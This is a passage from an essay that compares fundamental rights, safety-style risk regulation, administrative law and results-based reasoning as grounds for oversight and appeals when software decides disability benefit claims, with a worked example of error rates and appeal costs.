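Yeung and colleagues have little faith in self-regulation because they think it naive to expect AI companies, which compete to be first, to keep voluntary promises that slow them down. Self-regulation has worked in a few industries, such as American nuclear power after the accident at Three Mile Island, where companies saw that they would succeed or fail together.

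Human rights law also gives engineers and lawyers a shared definition of harm. Engineers may use "bias" for anything from a skewed sample to unlawful discrimination, and a company can define the word so narrowly that its product passes. Discrimination law has tests for direct and indirect discrimination. Other rights help identify harms that a test for bias would miss, such as the loss of liberty when a risk score keeps someone in prison. *Towards a Human Rights-Based Approach to Ethical AI Governance in Europe* (2024) similarly calls human rights the common denominator between law and ethics.

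The Council of Europe took up this approach before it drafted its AI treaty. *Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021) explains the treaty's feasibility study. The study started from rights that international law already protected and proposed nine principles for applying them to AI. Once in a treaty or statute, the principles would become rights for individuals and obligations for those who build and use the systems.

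In *Beyond a Human Rights–Based Approach to AI Governance*, Nathalie Smuha accepts that rights can guide AI governance but warns against expecting too much of them. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Research summary* (2020), she thinks the components of governance have to come from more concrete rules.

These arguments show fairly easily that voluntary codes are inadequate. But aviation law also has internationally agreed standards, a method for weighing safety against cost, and regulators who can ground an aircraft. So only the constitutional reason, among the four that Yeung and colleagues give, clearly distinguishes human rights from other binding law.

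### Treating a wrong refusal as a safety failure

Aviation shows how much regulators can achieve without a constitutional right to a safe flight. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, report that in 1959 a passenger in the United States or Canada had a 1 in 25,000 chance of a fatal crash on each departure. The odds in the United States or the EU are now about 1 in 29 million. Better engines and instruments presumably contributed too, so the rules don't explain all of the improvement.

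Yeung and colleagues themselves borrow a method from safety law, the "safety case" used in offshore oil drilling. The operator must identify the major hazards, choose how to control them and convince an expert regulator that its choices are good enough. The regulator then checks on site that the controls work. The operator also has a general duty to do whatever is reasonably practicable about every hazard, so it can't defend itself by pointing to completed forms.

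This method would require a benefits agency to monitor wrong refusals as a hazard. The agency would have to record them, report serious ones and change the system when a pattern appeared. Human reviewers would be one possible control, and the agency would have to show that they caught mistakes, much as Green would require. Eguiluz and colleagues share Green's worry that token overseers make bad decisions look legitimate.

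A justification without fundamental rights is weakest on remedies. A regulator can order an agency to withdraw a faulty program, but withdrawing it doesn't compensate the claimants it has already refused. An injured airline passenger can sue for damages, but a refused claimant would need some other branch of law to provide a similar way to claim them.

The AI Act tries to combine the two approaches. The legal scholars Marco Almada and Nicolas Petit have called it a medley of product safety and fundamental rights. Pavlidis (2026), in *The EU AI Act and the Rights-Based Approach to Technological Governance*, is optimistic about the combination. He notes that the Act bans some practices because they are incompatible with rights, and that its definition of a "serious incident" includes breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights as well as physical harm.

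Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2022), in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making*, are much more critical. They argue that the European Commission's 2021 draft, by concentrating on high-risk systems, already accepts some violations of rights elsewhere. They say the Commission found that rules applying regardless of risk would enforce existing rights law more effectively, but rejected them because of the cost to authorities and companies.

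A regulator with 50 inspectors has to set priorities, and it can reasonably inspect a system that decides on disability benefits before one that books meeting rooms. Setting priorities becomes a problem for rights when people affected by a supposedly low-risk system have no other way to complain. In the EU, they can usually complain under the GDPR, which doesn't depend on the AI Act's risk classes.

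### Hearings and reasons without a bill of rights

English judges required fair hearings long before the country had a modern catalogue of rights. In *Cooper v Wandsworth Board of Works* (1863), a local board demolished a man's partly built house because he had not notified it of the work. The statute allowed the demolition and did not mention a hearing, but the judges held that the board should have heard him first. Administrative law of this kind also requires officials to stay within their powers, consider the relevant facts and, in many situations, give reasons. Together, these duties give a refused claimant most of what she would get from the right to an effective remedy.

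Administrative law can require a human decision-maker for reasons unrelated to dignity. If a statute gives a power to an official, she generally needs legal authority to hand it to a program. Britain's Social Security Act 1998 provides that authority by letting a computer make benefit decisions as long as an official is responsible for its operation.

Requiring a human decision can help the government rather than the individual. In *Pintarich* (2018), an Australian taxpayer received a computer-generated letter that seemed to settle his debt, including the interest. The tax office later demanded more interest. Two of the three judges held that the letter was not a binding decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of making one.

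Monitoring is harder to derive from administrative law. Judges usually review one decision at a time, and the duty to consider relevant facts gives them only a limited basis for asking how the agency treated thousands of other people. *Building Global Algorithmic Accountability Regimes*, which starts from human rights, therefore calls for a "web of interactive legal frameworks" that includes administrative law. Administrative law also does not cover most private companies, and in many countries parliament can override it with a clearly worded statute.

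### Counting the mistakes

One could also ignore rights and procedures and ask which arrangement produces the best results. Cass Sunstein has argued that a well-designed algorithm can avoid cognitive biases, such as the tendency of judges deciding on bail to give too much weight to the current charge. Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued in 2017 that American agencies could use machine learning without breaking existing constitutional and administrative law. Their argument is about what the law permits, but it removes a legal obstacle to choosing between officials and software by their results.

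This approach requires monitoring, because nobody can compare results without measuring them. Human oversight is justified only if it improves those results. If reviewers worsen the decisions of accurate software, as research on combined decisions suggests they often do, the agency should move them to other work. Huq defends a similar idea, but as a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. An appeal is worthwhile if it corrects enough mistakes to justify its cost, or reveals faults that the agency can then fix for everyone.

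### One benefit, four foundations

Suppose that 10,000 people apply for a disability benefit each year and 6,000 of them are entitled to it. The agency has tested three ways of deciding:

| Who decides | Entitled people refused | Others accepted | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials alone | 900 | 600 | 1,500 |
| Officials who review the software's proposals | 660 | 500 | 1,160 |
| Software alone | 480 | 400 | 880 |

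Someone who looks only at results would let the software decide. A safety regulator would probably agree, provided the agency kept looking for practicable ways to reduce the 480 wrong refusals. Administrative law would allow it if parliament had authorised decisions by software. Fundamental rights might also allow it if other safeguards protected applicants well enough.

At these error rates, all four foundations also support some form of appeal, though risk regulation would need another branch of law to provide it. If 1,000 refused applicants appeal, each appeal costs the agency €400, and 240 succeed, the agency pays about €1,700 for each mistake it corrects, which is good value if the benefit is worth €6,000 a year.

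Justifications based on rights and on results lead to different conclusions when the software improves. Suppose it now refuses only 20 entitled people, 800 applicants still appeal, and 10 of them succeed. Each correction then costs €32,000, more than five years of the benefit. The agency could help more people by abolishing appeals and spending the money on home visits, for example. If only results mattered, it should do that, unless appeals have other benefits, such as making the agency more careful. Article 47 of the Charter would not allow it, because the ten people have a right to a tribunal however few they are.

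Justifying oversight by its results and justifying it by rights can also lead to different decisions when a group has unusual needs. Suppose that 60 of the 480 entitled people refused by the software belong to a group of 100 with a rare illness whose symptoms come and go. Officials would have refused only 15 of the 100, so sending these cases to them would prevent 45 mistakes. Someone judging by results would favour this if it were cheap, but not if the same money could prevent 150 mistakes among other applicants. Under equality law, the agency would have to justify leaving disabled people with this illness a 60% chance of a wrong refusal when the average is 8%. It might succeed, but preventing more mistakes elsewhere would not be a sufficient justification by itself.

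| | Fundamental rights | Risk regulation | Administrative law | Best results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must an official decide first? | Only if no other safeguard is adequate | Only if this lowers the risk | Yes, unless the law authorises software | Not if officials add mistakes |
| Must the agency count its mistakes? | Yes, if it is to justify the harm they do | Yes, continuously | Only to a limited extent | Yes |
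| Does each refused applicant get reasons? | Yes | Not necessarily | Usually | If reasons prevent or correct enough mistakes |
| Can she have the refusal reversed? | Yes, by a tribunal | Not by the safety regulator | Yes, or at least sent back for a new decision | As long as appeals are worth their cost |
| Can parliament abolish that route? | Not without an adequate replacement | Yes | Usually | Yes, if results improve |

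### Are rights too vague or too individual?

An engineer can't program "respect human dignity" into a benefits system. Orwat and colleagues list several competing concepts for each of dignity, privacy and fairness, and argue that somebody has to choose among them before anyone can test a system. Yeung and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their own proposal, since they expect freedom of expression, conscience and association to be "fiendishly difficult" to build into software.

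Chatham House (2023) calls it a myth that human rights are vague and says the norms are relatively clear. Smuha argues more convincingly that abstract principles can apply to technologies their drafters never imagined, and that judges and legislators turn those principles into concrete rules over time. Safety law's duty to do what is "reasonably practicable" is just as imprecise, and its meaning became fairly clear only after courts had applied it in many cases.

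The objection is also weaker for the duties at issue here. Yeung and colleagues expect rights to contest a decision, to privacy and to non-discrimination to be easier to translate into software requirements. A developer can design a benefits system to store the data behind each result, produce a statement of reasons and let an official reverse the outcome. But the rights don't specify how many wrong refusals are acceptable. Orwat and colleagues don't want to leave such questions to the courts, because a ruling requires someone to sue, may take years and may not fit the next case. They want legislatures to decide after a public debate. That seems right, but the legislature would then determine much of what the duty requires in practice.

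Some harms are collective. If newspapers report that an agency's software wrongly accuses people of fraud, some eligible people may never apply. They have no decision to appeal against and may not appear in the agency's statistics. Orwat and colleagues also worry that software that calculates individual prices could weaken arrangements based on solidarity, such as health insurance, even if it treated everyone lawfully. Such harms can develop slowly, and their causes are hard to prove.

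Smuha considers this a weak objection, because healthy and educated individuals with secure rights also benefit society. That may be true, but it doesn't help the people who never apply. A better answer is that rights law has some collective tools, including claims by organisations and statistical evidence of discrimination. These tools cover groups that equality law recognises, but they barely address the loss of solidarity or who gains from automation. Yeung and colleagues concede that human rights do not cover every value that AI may threaten. Risk regulation and a comparison of results are better suited to harms spread thinly over a whole population, provided that someone measures those harms.

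### Balancing, paperwork and scores

The state can limit most rights if it has a good enough reason, and sceptics point out that it often finds one. Courts allowed the German microcensus and air passenger screening to continue, and Edward Bridges lost his argument about proportionality. Legislators also do some of the balancing between rights and other interests before any case begins. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, complains that the AI Act and the Council of Europe's treaty are "so full of exceptions, exemptions, and derogations" that they make a mockery of rights-based governance.

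Proportionality rarely stops a government from pursuing its aim, as the sceptics rightly say, but it often changes the means. The air passenger ruling, for example, left the screening in place but attached many conditions to it. Anyone who compares results also balances interests, but may not ask whether a milder measure would have worked or whether a few people bear most of the burden.

Orwat and colleagues object that the AI Act leaves much of the balancing to standards bodies and to the companies that develop the systems, whose profits are at stake. This criticism still applies to the Act as adopted, which lets most providers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance. It is a good reason to have a regulator or a court check the result, but not a reason to abandon balancing.

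Rights most easily turn into paperwork in impact assessments. *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework for AI* (2021), a proposal that Leslie's team wrote for the Council of Europe, has four parts: a preliminary risk analysis, consultation with the people affected, a full impact assessment, and a structured argument with evidence that the system meets its goals. The template for the preliminary analysis alone is more than 130 pages long. Orwat and colleagues fear that if standards prescribe only procedures, companies will focus on following them and neglect the people at risk.

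The framework does address this, since it includes access to a remedy and continued monitoring after release. Chatham House similarly recommends that governments supervise such assessments and provide remedies for breaches. Under the general duty in safety law, too, an operator that has filled in every form can still be liable for a hazard it should have dealt with. But even a safety case has weaknesses. Yeung and colleagues cite the criticism that engineers who set out to prove a system safe tend to look for evidence that it is. An assessment under Article 27 of the AI Act would therefore be more useful if claimants could obtain it and use it against the agency in court. An agency that had predicted a harm and done nothing would then be in a worse position than one that had never thought of it, so a regulator would also have to punish careless predictions.

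Orwat and colleagues object most fundamentally that some violations should never be quantified. Experiments cannot show how much humiliation is acceptable, although they can often establish the dose at which a chemical harms people. A metric with a scale may suggest that an agency can respect someone's dignity to 95%. They mention a case in which a Finnish tribunal objected to a lender's automated credit decision, partly because it considered statistics about other people an inadequate basis for judging the applicant.

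The paper's warning about scales is sound, but its argument goes too far in suggesting that tolerating error rates in risk scores for offenders can mean tolerating violations of dignity, through the imprisonment of people who should be free. Every criminal court sometimes convicts an innocent person, yet few people would conclude that trials violate dignity. Dignity more plausibly forbids telling the innocent person that her conviction falls within the permitted error rate and refusing to reopen her case. On this view, an agency may use risk numbers to decide where to look for mistakes, but not to dismiss someone who says she has found one.

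### What only rights add

None of the rival justifications fully explains why the ten successful appellants in the disability example should keep their appeal when abolishing it would help more people. Administrative law comes closest, since it also lets a person challenge an individual decision regardless of the agency's overall record. But that protection usually lasts only until parliament changes the statute. A constitutional right also binds parliament, and it puts the burden on the state to show that a replacement is adequate.

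Fundamental rights therefore add more to the rank of the duties than to their content. The duties to hold hearings and give reasons are old ideas from administrative law, which the EU later wrote into Article 41 of the Charter, and regulators of drugs and aircraft know more than constitutional judges about monitoring failures. The value of the higher rank depends on the country. British judges can declare that an act of parliament violates the European Convention but can't strike it down, so if such an act abolished a benefit applicant's right to appeal, she might have to go to the court in Strasbourg. In an EU member state, a national judge would have to set aside the rule that abolished her appeal if EU law governs the benefit.
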